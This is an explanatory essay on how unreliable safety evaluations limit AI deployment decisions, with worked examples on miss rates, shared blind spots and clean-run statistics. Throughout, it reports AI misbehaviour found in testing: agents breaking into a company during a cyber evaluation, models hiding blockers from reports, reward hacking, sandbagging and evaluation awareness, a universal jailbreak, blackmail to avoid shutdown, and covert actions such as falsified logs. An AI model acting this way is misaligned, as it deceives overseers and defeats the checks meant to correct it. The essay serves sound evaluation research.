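# How the reliability of safety evaluations limits decisions to deploy AI systems

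## What a deployment decision asks of a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation tests what harm an AI system could do, how it tends to behave, or how well its protections hold. Companies that build large AI models run these tests before release and publish some of the results. Outside bodies run others, among them the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. The results inform a readiness decision, which is a judgment that a system may be used under stated conditions, whether inside the company, by a few chosen customers or by the public.

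Customers and regulators often have little besides safety evaluations to help them judge whether an AI system is safe. But these evaluations are measurements with errors, and how much the errors matter depends on what the decision-maker needs to know.

### From training to general release

Suppose a developer has almost finished training Model K, a language model that can write and run code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for such a model (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before the model moves to each next stage.

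During research, Model K works inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no live internet access. Staff have to run the model to learn whether running it is safe, so the test itself can cause harm. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as a reason to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, but OpenAI treats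 that as an aspiration for now.

The next stage is limited internal use, in which employees give Model K practical work that may involve the company's own code and credentials. The users are few and mostly trustworthy, so the reviewers care mainly about what the model does without being asked and whether monitors would catch it.

During staged access, people outside the developer start using Model K. For example, OpenAI at first let only a few vetted customers use GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding security flaws and working out how to exploit them. It planned to admit the programme's other approved customers over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. General release then opens Model K to everyone, including people who will spend weeks trying to get around its protections.

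The developer may later decide to let customers retrain Model K on their own data, or to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The original tests didn't cover either arrangement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for risks of severe harm, requires a new assessment after such a change if the old reports no longer reasonably apply. Access to similar capabilities can also widen through another product. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI put models with comparable cyber capabilities on open sale two weeks after restricting GPT-6 Cyber to vetted teams.

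### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information across five stages, from the first idea through acquiring materials to releasing the agent. It uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a refusal would hide information the model can supply.

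A behaviour evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it could act in several ways. For example, testers might ask Model K to repair a program, but remove a file needed for the repair, then check whether the model's final report discloses the problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists this kind of concealment among the failures the company tests for. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety-testing document published with that release, has a section on "blocker deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two GPT-6.2 models omitted known obstacles from their reports more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did.

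A safeguard evaluation measures protections such as trained refusals, filters, monitors and account controls. AISI's testers attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden cyber content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the testers built software to carry the pattern from one turn of the conversation to the next.

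One kind of evidence can't substitute for another. Model K might score highly on tests of pathogen knowledge, behave well with ordinary users and still have safeguards that the first competent attacker could bypass. A refusal counts as a success in a safeguard test but makes the sample unusable in a capability test. Practice is probably least settled for evaluating behaviour. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators expressly leaves open how they should test claims about misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' or users' intentions.

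### What produces a score

Suppose Model K solves 31% of a set of hacking tasks. Unlike the model's size, this score also depends on the whole evaluation infrastructure, meaning everything apart from the model that goes into a test result.

Some of the evaluation's tasks may be faulty, with a wrong answer key or a missing file. Others may have leaked into the training data, so the model recalls the answer instead of working it out. A tool in the computing environment that crashes at random can also make a good attempt fail.

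A model's results also depend on its harness, the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which it works on a task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when the harness used compaction, a method of preserving the relevant parts of a long session as it grows. A larger budget can also improve results. When AISI raised the budget on its own simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. Choices about harness and budget are part of elicitation, the effort to draw out the strongest performance or the worst behaviour a model can produce.

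Testers also need a way to score the model's responses. Sometimes a short program can check the answer. For open-ended responses, testers may use human experts or an automated judge, which is a language model that scores another model's responses and makes mistakes of its own.

Analysis comes last and can change the result substantially. METR reports a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, at which it predicts that an AI agent will succeed at a given rate. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut without doing the intended work. When METR stopped counting those successes, its estimate for the same model fell to about 6 hours.

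### How a score becomes a decision

Company safety frameworks set thresholds that link test results to action. OpenAI's framework, for example, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. At "High", a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deployment. At "Critical", the model could open a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, and safeguards are also required during development. *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance.

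These thresholds are descriptions in words, and no test reads them off directly. OpenAI therefore runs automated "scalable evaluations" on proxies, each with an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the real one. For Model K, the procedure would run roughly like this:

1. Staff run the automated tests and compile the scores, with any doubts about them, into a Capabilities Report.
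2. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether Model K has crossed a threshold. It may ask for "deep dives", such as expert attacks or laboratory studies, before it answers.
3. If Model K has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways harm could happen, the protections against each, and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes.
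5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

The output of a safety evaluation is a short verdict. For GPT-6.2, thezvi quotes determinations that both models reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, but only the larger one, Astra, reached High in self-improvement.

The group uses judgment twice in this procedure, first to decide from proxy scores whether a model has reached a threshold, and then to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough. OpenAI acknowledges this and describes the threshold determination as holistic. If a capability test underestimates Model K and its scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. No Safeguards Report is then required, so the examination that might have made up for the error may never happen.

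The details will change, because OpenAI last updated this version in April 2025 and a replacement was on the way by August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Law now affects the process too, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework describing how its practices line up with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

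### Why "it failed" is weaker than "it succeeded"

If Model K breaks into a well-defended test network and reviewers confirm that it took no shortcut, the developer knows that the model can do it. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with that harness, budget and set of prompts, and a better-equipped attacker might succeed next month with the same model. OpenAI therefore regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on capability.

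Testing can confirm a dangerous capability more easily than it can rule one out. OpenAI first said that Astra might reach the Critical cyber threshold and then, after gathering more evidence, that it did. To conclude instead that Astra could not reach the threshold, OpenAI would have needed an argument that no credible effort would have succeeded, and a list of failed attempts only partly supports that argument.

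Safeguard tests are similarly lopsided. One working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can be bypassed, but a week without finding one is only weak evidence that it can't. A low success rate doesn't settle much either, because an attacker who can make fifty attempts needs only one to work. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to consider the expected cost of each success as well as the rate.

A model could also fail a test on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. This requires evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises it is being tested, whether or not this changes its behaviour. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developers to block deployment or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of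 those samples and in none of the comparison samples. The correct answers are reassuring, but evaluators have to be a little careful about relying on them.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement can lead to a bad decision because it lacks reliability or because it lacks validity. Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated with changes that should not matter. Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the claim drawn from it. Suppose an airline's limit is 23 kg and a suitcase weighs 25 kg. A luggage scale that reads 21, then 26, then 23, depending on how the traveller holds it, lacks reliability. A scale that has lost its calibration and reads 22 every time is perfectly reliable, but it lacks validity for this purpose because it puts the suitcase under the limit, and the traveller still has to pay at the airport.

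A test can be valid for ranking models without being valid for declaring any of them safe. A scale that reads low by the same amount for every suitcase still shows which of two is heavier. Likewise, testing every model with the same harness can support a fair comparison between them while understating what each could do with a better one.

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes clear examples of both faults. Trivial formatting changes, such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A), could shift accuracy on a popular multiple-choice test by about 5%. This was a failure of reliability, and a shift of that size could carry Model K across an indicative threshold. Some of Anthropic's models also scored 0 on a test of social bias, where 0 means no bias. Staff took this for progress until a colleague asked whether the models were answering the questions, which they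 were not. This was a failure of validity, and rerunning the test would not have exposed it because the models would have scored 0 again.

### Misses and false alarms

When a test ends in a verdict, its errors come in two sorts. The miss rate is the share of truly dangerous models that the test passes as acceptable. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable models that the test flags as dangerous. Imagine 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous:

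| | Test flags the model | Test passes the model | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Truly acceptable | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The test misses 2 of the 10 unacceptable models, a miss rate of 20%, and flags 9 of the 90 acceptable ones, a false alarm rate of 10%. These rates are easy to misread because they are calculated along the rows, while a developer with a test result reads down a column. Of the 17 models that the test flags, 9 are acceptable, so more than half of the alarms are false even though the false alarm rate is 10%.

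OpenAI says that it wants evaluations with high precision and high recall. Recall is the share of dangerous models that the test catches (one minus the miss rate), here 80%. Precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, here 8 out of 17, or 47%. For a given test, raising one usually lowers the other. Testers who lower the score at which they raise an alarm might catch a ninth dangerous model but also flag 20 more acceptable ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does. A miss can put a dangerous model into use without the safeguards it needs, while a false alarm causes delay and unnecessary protections.

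The same two rates apply when an automated judge grades single responses. A miss is a harmful answer that the judge passes, and a false alarm is a harmless answer that it flags.

A real developer has no such table. It has only Model K and a few earlier models, with no independent record of which ones were actually dangerous, so it must estimate the miss rate indirectly or assume it.

### The question in dispute

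Errors like these raise the question that the organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, ask in *Can We Trust AI Evaluation?*: "When is AI evaluation evidence strong enough to guide deployment decisions?" People who agree that current tests are flawed still disagree about what to do next. Some would improve the measurements before doing other safety work. Others would train safer models first and accept rough measurements in the meantime. Still others would base the decision less on pre-release tests and more on restricted access, monitoring in use and the ability to withdraw a system.

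## The case for improving evaluations first

Suppose the developer gives Model K a new round of safety training, and K then refuses more harmful requests in the company's tests. K may be safer, or it may only have learned to recognise the tests. The argument for improving evaluations first is that a developer who can't tell which is true doesn't know whether the training worked and has no good basis for releasing K. OpenAI has similarly said that nobody can claim progress on alignment without measuring it.

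### The evaluation gap

Much of the evidence for this view comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They found an "evaluation gap", meaning that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk".

Many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can often find the right answer by a shortcut. Even a valid benchmark may reveal little about how a model will behave with users. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical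 advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Testers also can't anticipate every failure. Some models that had learned to refuse harmful requests complied when researchers rephrased the requests in the past tense.

Bengio and colleagues also found that testing had become harder since their previous report in January 2025, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. They warn against relying heavily on a test that finds no problems, especially if the testers had little time or limited access to the model. Their finding supports the case for better measurement, but they make no policy recommendations and do not argue that it should come first. The remedy they discuss most is to layer several imperfect safeguards.

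Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) is closer to a manifesto. Apollo mainly worried that testers couldn't say how capable a model was, because people kept finding better ways to prompt it. Google had just announced that its Gemini Ultra model beat GPT-4 on a standard knowledge test. Gemini Ultra won with a new prompting technique but lost with an older one, and within days Microsoft narrowly beat its score with another technique. Those models are long out of date, but the problem remains, since AISI's results were still improving at the largest token budget it tried.

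Apollo compared dangerous capability testing to aviation in the early twentieth century, when pioneers were still trying to make aeroplanes fly reliably. Aviation developed informal norms between about 1920 and 1950, and began to base its safety standards on statistics after about 1960. Apollo wanted evaluations to improve until testers could say that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use.

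In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) argue that an organisation should act only when its confidence that the evidence justifies the action exceeds a threshold set beforehand, and that the threshold should be higher where mistakes are more serious. They imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and record the same 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the model through a randomised rollout, logs every case in which a doctor overrules it, and monitors it for drift. Hospital B let doctors use it as they pleased and has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah argue that only Hospital A can defend a confident decision to deploy, although the model is equally safe in both.

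### The bumpers plan

*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, turns this emphasis on detection into a plan. Bowman doubts that developers will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a particular training run will succeed. He proposes that they train with existing methods and audit the model several times along the way. If an audit finds a warning sign, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training, change something and try again. Monitoring after release would give them further chances to catch a problem.

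The plan depends on whether misalignment can be detected. Bowman hypothesizes that if an early system of roughly human-expert ability is misaligned enough to do unrecoverable harm, some known technique could reveal this beforehand. He doesn't think any single technique is reliable enough, so he wants about half a dozen that are largely independent of each other, including hostile prompting, prompts that take the model out of its usual role as an assistant, and inspection of its internal workings. He expects the hypothesis to start failing for systems that reason much better than people.

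In its favour, Bowman reports essentially no naturally occurring case of misalignment that thorough testing of this kind clearly could not have caught. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nobody would know to count a misaligned model that had passed every audit and not yet done visible harm.

### How much a pass lowers the risk

The protection such a plan gives depends on how often the whole assessment, with all its tests combined, passes a dangerous model. This miss rate is M, and the assessment's false alarm rate is F.

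Imagine 1,000 models like K, of which 100 are dangerous, so that the prior (the probability of danger before testing) is 10%. If M is 20% and F is 5%, the assessment passes 20 of the dangerous models and 855 of the 900 acceptable ones. Of the 875 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, or 2.3%. The general rule is easiest to write in odds, here the number of dangerous models for each acceptable one:

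odds of danger after a pass = prior odds × M / (1 − F)

The prior odds are 100 to 900, or 1/9, and passing the assessment multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

Suppose the developer can make only one improvement. Better testing that halves M would reduce the remaining probability of danger from 2.3% to 1.2%, while safer training that halves the prior would reduce it to 1.1%. Halving the prior helps slightly more because going from 10% to 5% cuts the odds from 1/9 to 1/19, a reduction of slightly more than half. A developer can therefore make up for a mediocre assessment with a safer model. If the prior was 1%, even an assessment that misses half of all dangerous models leaves a risk of only about 0.5%. On these assumptions, the quality of evaluation affects how safe a released model is likely to be but doesn't set an absolute limit on its safety.

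The false alarm rate, F, has little effect on the risk that remains after a system passes. If F rose from 5% to 20%, that risk would rise from 2.3% to 2.7%. Better evaluations give developers more confidence in a pass mainly because they miss fewer problems.

### Tests that share a blind spot

Running more tests is the obvious way to miss fewer dangerous models. If three tests each miss 20% of these models and the tests' errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

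But some dangerous models might pass every test for the same reason. Let u be the share of dangerous models in this shared blind spot, and suppose each test misses 20% of the others. With k tests, the combined miss rate is u + (1 − u) × 0.2ᵏ. If u is 5%, the results are as follows:

| Number of tests | Combined miss rate, independent errors | Combined miss rate, 5% blind spot |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
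| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.2% |

More tests would bring the miss rate closer to 5% but never below it. With a 5% blind spot, the second test catches 63% of the dangerous models that got past the first, the third catches 35% of what is left, and the fourth only 11%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) makes the same point about audits of AI agents, where a second reviewer adds only the chance of catching what the first one missed. The paper's model also allows for auditors who find a fault and don't report it. It assumes that the least independent outside auditors report 60% of the faults they catch, so a developer may have to count unreported faults as part of the miss rate.

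At this point evaluation does cap how confident a developer can be that a model is safe. With a 10% prior and a 5% blind spot, no number of passes can bring the probability of danger below about 0.55%, even if the tests raise no false alarms. A developer who needs it below 0.1% can either find a test that detects dangers in the blind spot or train models so that the prior is below about 2% before testing starts.

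Safety tests can share a blind spot in several ways. If they all use the same weak harness, they will all underestimate the same models. Evaluation awareness could have a similar effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is under test. All the results then depend on that strategy, and combining many tests can't give testers more information than the strategy reveals. Collections of studies can have the same fault. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a set of studies that each make scheming (a model secretly working against its developers) look unlikely but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all the studies are wrong, and anyone who combined them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

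Engineers of safety-critical software met this problem decades ago. They hoped to get very reliable systems by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the best-known experiment, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this can happen even if the teams have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others for every team. Separate teams of evaluators would probably overlook some of the same dangerous models, simply because those models are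 hard to catch.

Bowman wants the checks to be very different from each other because he sees the danger of correlated failures, but he also points out that his plan could make a blind spot worse. Take the 1,000 models again, with 5 of the 100 dangerous ones in the blind spot. If retraining fixes every fault that the tests reveal and no others, only those 5 models are still dangerous. This is a large improvement, from 10% to 0.5%. But all 5 pass every test, so the miss rate for the remaining dangerous models is 100%, and another round of passes gives the developer no further information. Retraining might also teach models to hide faults from the tests, which would put more of them in the blind spot. Bowman thinks that a developer with a full set of excellent checks might be able to retrain and retest thousands of times without much harm, whereas one with two or three checks and bad luck might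 undermine those checks within a few rounds.

### What a clean record proves

If K's true rate of harmful responses is p, and each test request is drawn independently from the mix that real users will send, the probability that K handles n requests without a harmful response is (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli use the same formula for software. This probability is also the miss rate of a test that K passes only if it gives no harmful responses. It equals 5% when p is approximately 3/n.

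After 3,000 clean runs, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that K fails less than about once in 1,000 uses, which still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses as a first approximation, but this doesn't account for attackers who adapt to what they see.

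The rule is a little rough for small samples, but the exact calculation is easy for them. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation protocol admitted no false signals in a control test with 20 components. The paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the error rate rather than claiming it is zero.

Apollo hopes to be able to state that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 clean runs. A developer who stops at 3,000 has learned very little about failures that rare. A model that fails at a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 runs cleanly. If the prior probability that K was such a model was 10%, and the alternative was that K never fails, the clean record only lowers that probability to 7.6%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows more generally that for any testing budget, there is a harm rate below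 which finding no harm gives testers no useful information. A stricter judge can sometimes help because it counts borderline responses as harmful, which makes the event less rare.

In practice, testers find failures and keep testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rule for when to stop. As testing proceeds, testers calculate an upper bound on the chance of meeting a failure they haven't seen before, and they stop once the bound falls below a threshold chosen in advance. The guarantee is useful, but it assumes that test inputs are independent draws from one distribution, so it doesn't cover inputs that the distribution leaves out.

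Testing takes impractically long when a single failure would be a catastrophe. Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability, a period without failure gives only a 50:50 chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failure, so the observer would have to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

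The same arithmetic limits what researchers can learn about a blind spot. Bowman suggests that researchers who know all the checks should build deliberately misaligned models and try to get them past the checks. If the checks catch all 20 such models, the true share that would get through could still be as high as 13.9%. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below 5%, the checks would have to catch all of 59 models. Even then, the result would apply only to misaligned models like the ones the researchers built. Bowman calls such evidence indirect because models can be misaligned in so many ways.

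### Scores that vary from run to run

Random errors do less lasting damage than a blind spot because testers can average them out. The theory is old, as psychologists have studied unreliable tests for more than a century. *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter for evaluation researchers, praised Apollo's call for a science of evaluations but expressed concern that it might repeat existing work.

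Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, worked out in 1904 how far random error weakens a test's power to predict. Suppose that a model's score is its true score plus a random error. The reliability of the test is then the share of the variation in scores, across many models, that comes from differences in true scores. Spearman's result can be written as:

correlation of score with outcome = correlation of true score with outcome × √reliability

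A score's correlation with any outcome can't exceed the square root of the test's reliability. If the reliability is 0.5, the maximum correlation is 0.71. Averaging four independent runs would raise the reliability to 0.8 and the maximum correlation to 0.89.

This limit holds only if the errors are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose an automated judge gives long answers higher scores, and it scores both K's test responses and a sample of K's responses to real users. This bias affects both sets of scores, so the correlation between them can exceed Spearman's ceiling even though the test predicts harm no better. Reliability also depends on which models the testers compare. The same test will look less reliable among five similar models than among fifty very different ones, because the similar models have fewer real differences to detect.

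Spearman's limit also leaves room for a noisy test to be useful, because a ceiling of 0.71 is quite high. But a developer deciding only about K needs the miss rate, which Spearman's formula doesn't give.

### The weakest signal

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*, argue that every score should have an expiry date, because test questions leak into training data and conditions change. Their main complaint is about averages. In their example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factual accuracy. The mean of 0.79 hides the fact that the model is often wrong. Where safety is at stake, Gilda and Gilda would by default use the lowest score instead. On HELM Lite, a public leaderboard with 54 models, the five models with the highest average scores and the five with the highest minimum scores have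 no model in common.

They apply the same principle to evidence, so an overall judgment is no more reliable than the weakest signal behind it. For instance, they cap the reliability of automated judges at 0.70, so an assessment that combines such judges with careful human testing could be no more than 0.70 reliable.

The miss-rate calculation contradicts the lowest-score rule when several tests look for the same danger. Three tests that each catch about 80% of dangerous models together catch 94%, even with a 5% blind spot. Adding a weak fourth test that catches only a tenth of the dangerous models outside the blind spot would lower the combined miss rate from 5.8% to 5.7%. The fourth test might not be worth the extra false alarms, but it wouldn't make the other three worse. Under the lowest-score rule, it would reduce the score for the whole assessment to 10%. Gilda and Gilda accept that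 independent checks can reinforce each other, and they restrict the rule to cases where one failure undermines everything else.

Such cases are common. To conclude from a low hacking score that K can't break into a hospital's network, the developer needs three conditions to hold: the harness drew out K's full ability, the test network resembled a real one, and the scoring was right. If their chances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the conclusion can't be more than 80% certain. It is probably much less certain, because if the three conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 65%. The lowest value is therefore the most optimistic figure the developer could defend for this kind of reasoning, although Gilda and Gilda describe it as the conservative choice.

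A weak test also makes the whole assessment much less reliable when no other test checks for the same danger. Suppose half of all dangerous models are dangerous because of biology and half because of hacking. If the biology test misses 2% of the first group and the hacking test misses 40% of the second, the assessment as a whole misses 21% of dangerous models. Perfecting the biology test would only reduce this to 20%.

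### Where the prior comes from

People who would rather work on training can point out that the odds formula includes a prior. If, before any test, K's developer has good reason to think K is safe, a pass from an imperfect assessment may be enough to justify deploying it.

The usual reply is to ask where the prior came from. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer with no initial opinion who sees a development method succeed n times out of n. The observer should assign a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the next product also succeeding. A developer whose last eight models were all acceptable would therefore put the chance that the ninth is dangerous at 10%, the prior used for K. But the developer believes those eight models were acceptable largely because they passed evaluations. If the evaluations had a blind spot, some of the eight may have been dangerous, which would make the prior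 too low. A developer who then runs the same tests on K counts the same mistaken evidence twice.

This reply is a good one, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Some of the evidence for a prior comes from outside pre-release testing, such as how earlier models performed in real use and how K was trained. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous biological knowledge. A developer who removed that material has some reason to expect a safer model before testing it, though any sensible developer would still test whether the filter had worked. Evidence from earlier models also transfers imperfectly to new ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a good record supports a new product only if the product closely resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

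For very rare and very serious failures, confidence in a system has to come almost entirely from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants a system to have even odds of running for a million hours without failure but is willing to test it for only a thousand. The observer must more or less believe that the system meets that target before the test begins. A developer who wants that sort of assurance about K can't get it from testing K or from a record of earlier tests of the same kind.

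## The case for training safer models first

People who would put training first think developers already know enough about their models' flaws to start fixing them. Better testing does not fix those flaws. If a model conceals failures from its users, a more accurate test gives the developer a better estimate of how often this happens, but the users are no better off until someone trains the model to stop.

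*Alignment is not solved: But it increasingly looks solvable* (2026), an essay by Anthropic alignment researcher Jan Leike, gives an optimistic account of progress in fixing models' bad behavior. Leike was nervous in early 2025 because developers were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, and the resulting models behaved worse. OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, and most of these models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote an internal memo about the problem, which he now says "didn't age well". Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved at around the same time.

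Leike was most impressed by how little work it took to stop the blackmail and similar behaviour. Anthropic made some example data, some reinforcement learning prompts and some synthetic data for the reward model. The rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

Leike credits Anthropic's automated audits, in which one model tries to lead another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript, with guiding much of the work, and he doesn't claim that training should come before evaluation. He also calls these audits very imperfect, but an imperfect measure can still detect a big change. Suppose an automated judge misses 20% of K's harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. If training cuts the true rate of harmful responses from 10% to 1%, the measured rate will fall from 9.8% to 2.8%. The second figure is nearly three times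 too high, but the developer can still correctly conclude that K has improved, provided the judge makes the same kinds of error before and after the training.

More tests can't remove a blind spot that they all share, but training might also make K safer in situations that no test covers. This would require what K learns to generalise, meaning that it carries over to situations unlike the ones its developer trained and tested it on.

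### How safety training works

A language model first learns to predict text, which does not specifically train it to refuse dangerous requests or admit mistakes. Safety training then adjusts the model's weights to make some responses more likely and others less likely. Suppose the model can't repair a program because a file is missing, but reports that the repair is done. The developer can change this behavior in several ways.

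The simplest is to collect examples of honest reports and train K to reproduce them. The developer can also use preferences. People, or another model working from written principles, compare two of K's reports and choose the better one. In the classic version, a separate reward model learns to predict these choices, and K is then trained towards responses that the reward model scores highly. A cheaper method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), leaves out the reward model and trains K on the pairs themselves by reducing this loss:

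loss = −log σ(β × (gain for the preferred response − gain for the rejected response))

The gain for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before this training began, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as K shifts towards the preferred report and away from the rejected one. Lower values of the setting β allow K to drift further from its starting point.

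In reinforcement learning, K attempts the whole repair many times and a grader scores each attempt. K will learn to be honest if the grader checks its report against what happened, but it may learn to fake the repair if the grader checks only whether the program seems to work. This risk is one reason the scale-up worried Leike.

Models can also learn to reason about written rules. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes deliberative alignment, which trains a model to read a set of principles and think about how they apply before it acts. The aim is for the model to apply the principles to cases not covered in its training.

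All these methods change what a model tends to do but usually leave it able to do the opposite. Leike points out that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart.

### Training models not to scheme

OpenAI and Apollo Research tried using deliberative alignment to reduce scheming, which they define as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. They couldn't observe secret agendas directly, so they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. They found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

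*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes several of the scenarios. In one, the model privately fills in a survey that will decide what powers a later deployment gets. It must then give a copy to an "AI Safety Review Board", which will deny those powers if the answers look too power-seeking, and the testers check whether the model changes its answers. In another, the model gets an impossible programming task and may falsely claim to have finished it. A third strongly pushes the model towards some goal and has it record readings that exceed a required limit, to test whether it will falsify the log.

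OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short set of rules it had written before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and they rule out excuses such as the greater good. They also require the model to report any violations, and to refuse and alert someone if it can't comply. Apollo led the evaluation and had access to the models' hidden reasoning.

To test whether the training would generalise, the two organisations used 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments in total, that different researchers had built independently using different methods. The rate of covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold in both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but some rare, serious failures remained.

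OpenAI also tested conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, where a model might, for example, claim to have improved a user's code when it had not. Deception fell by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns against comparing this directly with the other results because the method was different, and it doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

Evaluation awareness may be part of the reason. When the researchers edited the models' written reasoning partway through a task, removing thoughts about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding such thoughts made them rarer. The training had also made the models more aware of being tested, so some of the drop from 13% to 0.4% probably came from models recognising the tests, though the experiment doesn't show how much. The halving in realistic conversations is probably the better guide for a developer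 who wants a cautious estimate of what this training would do for K's users.

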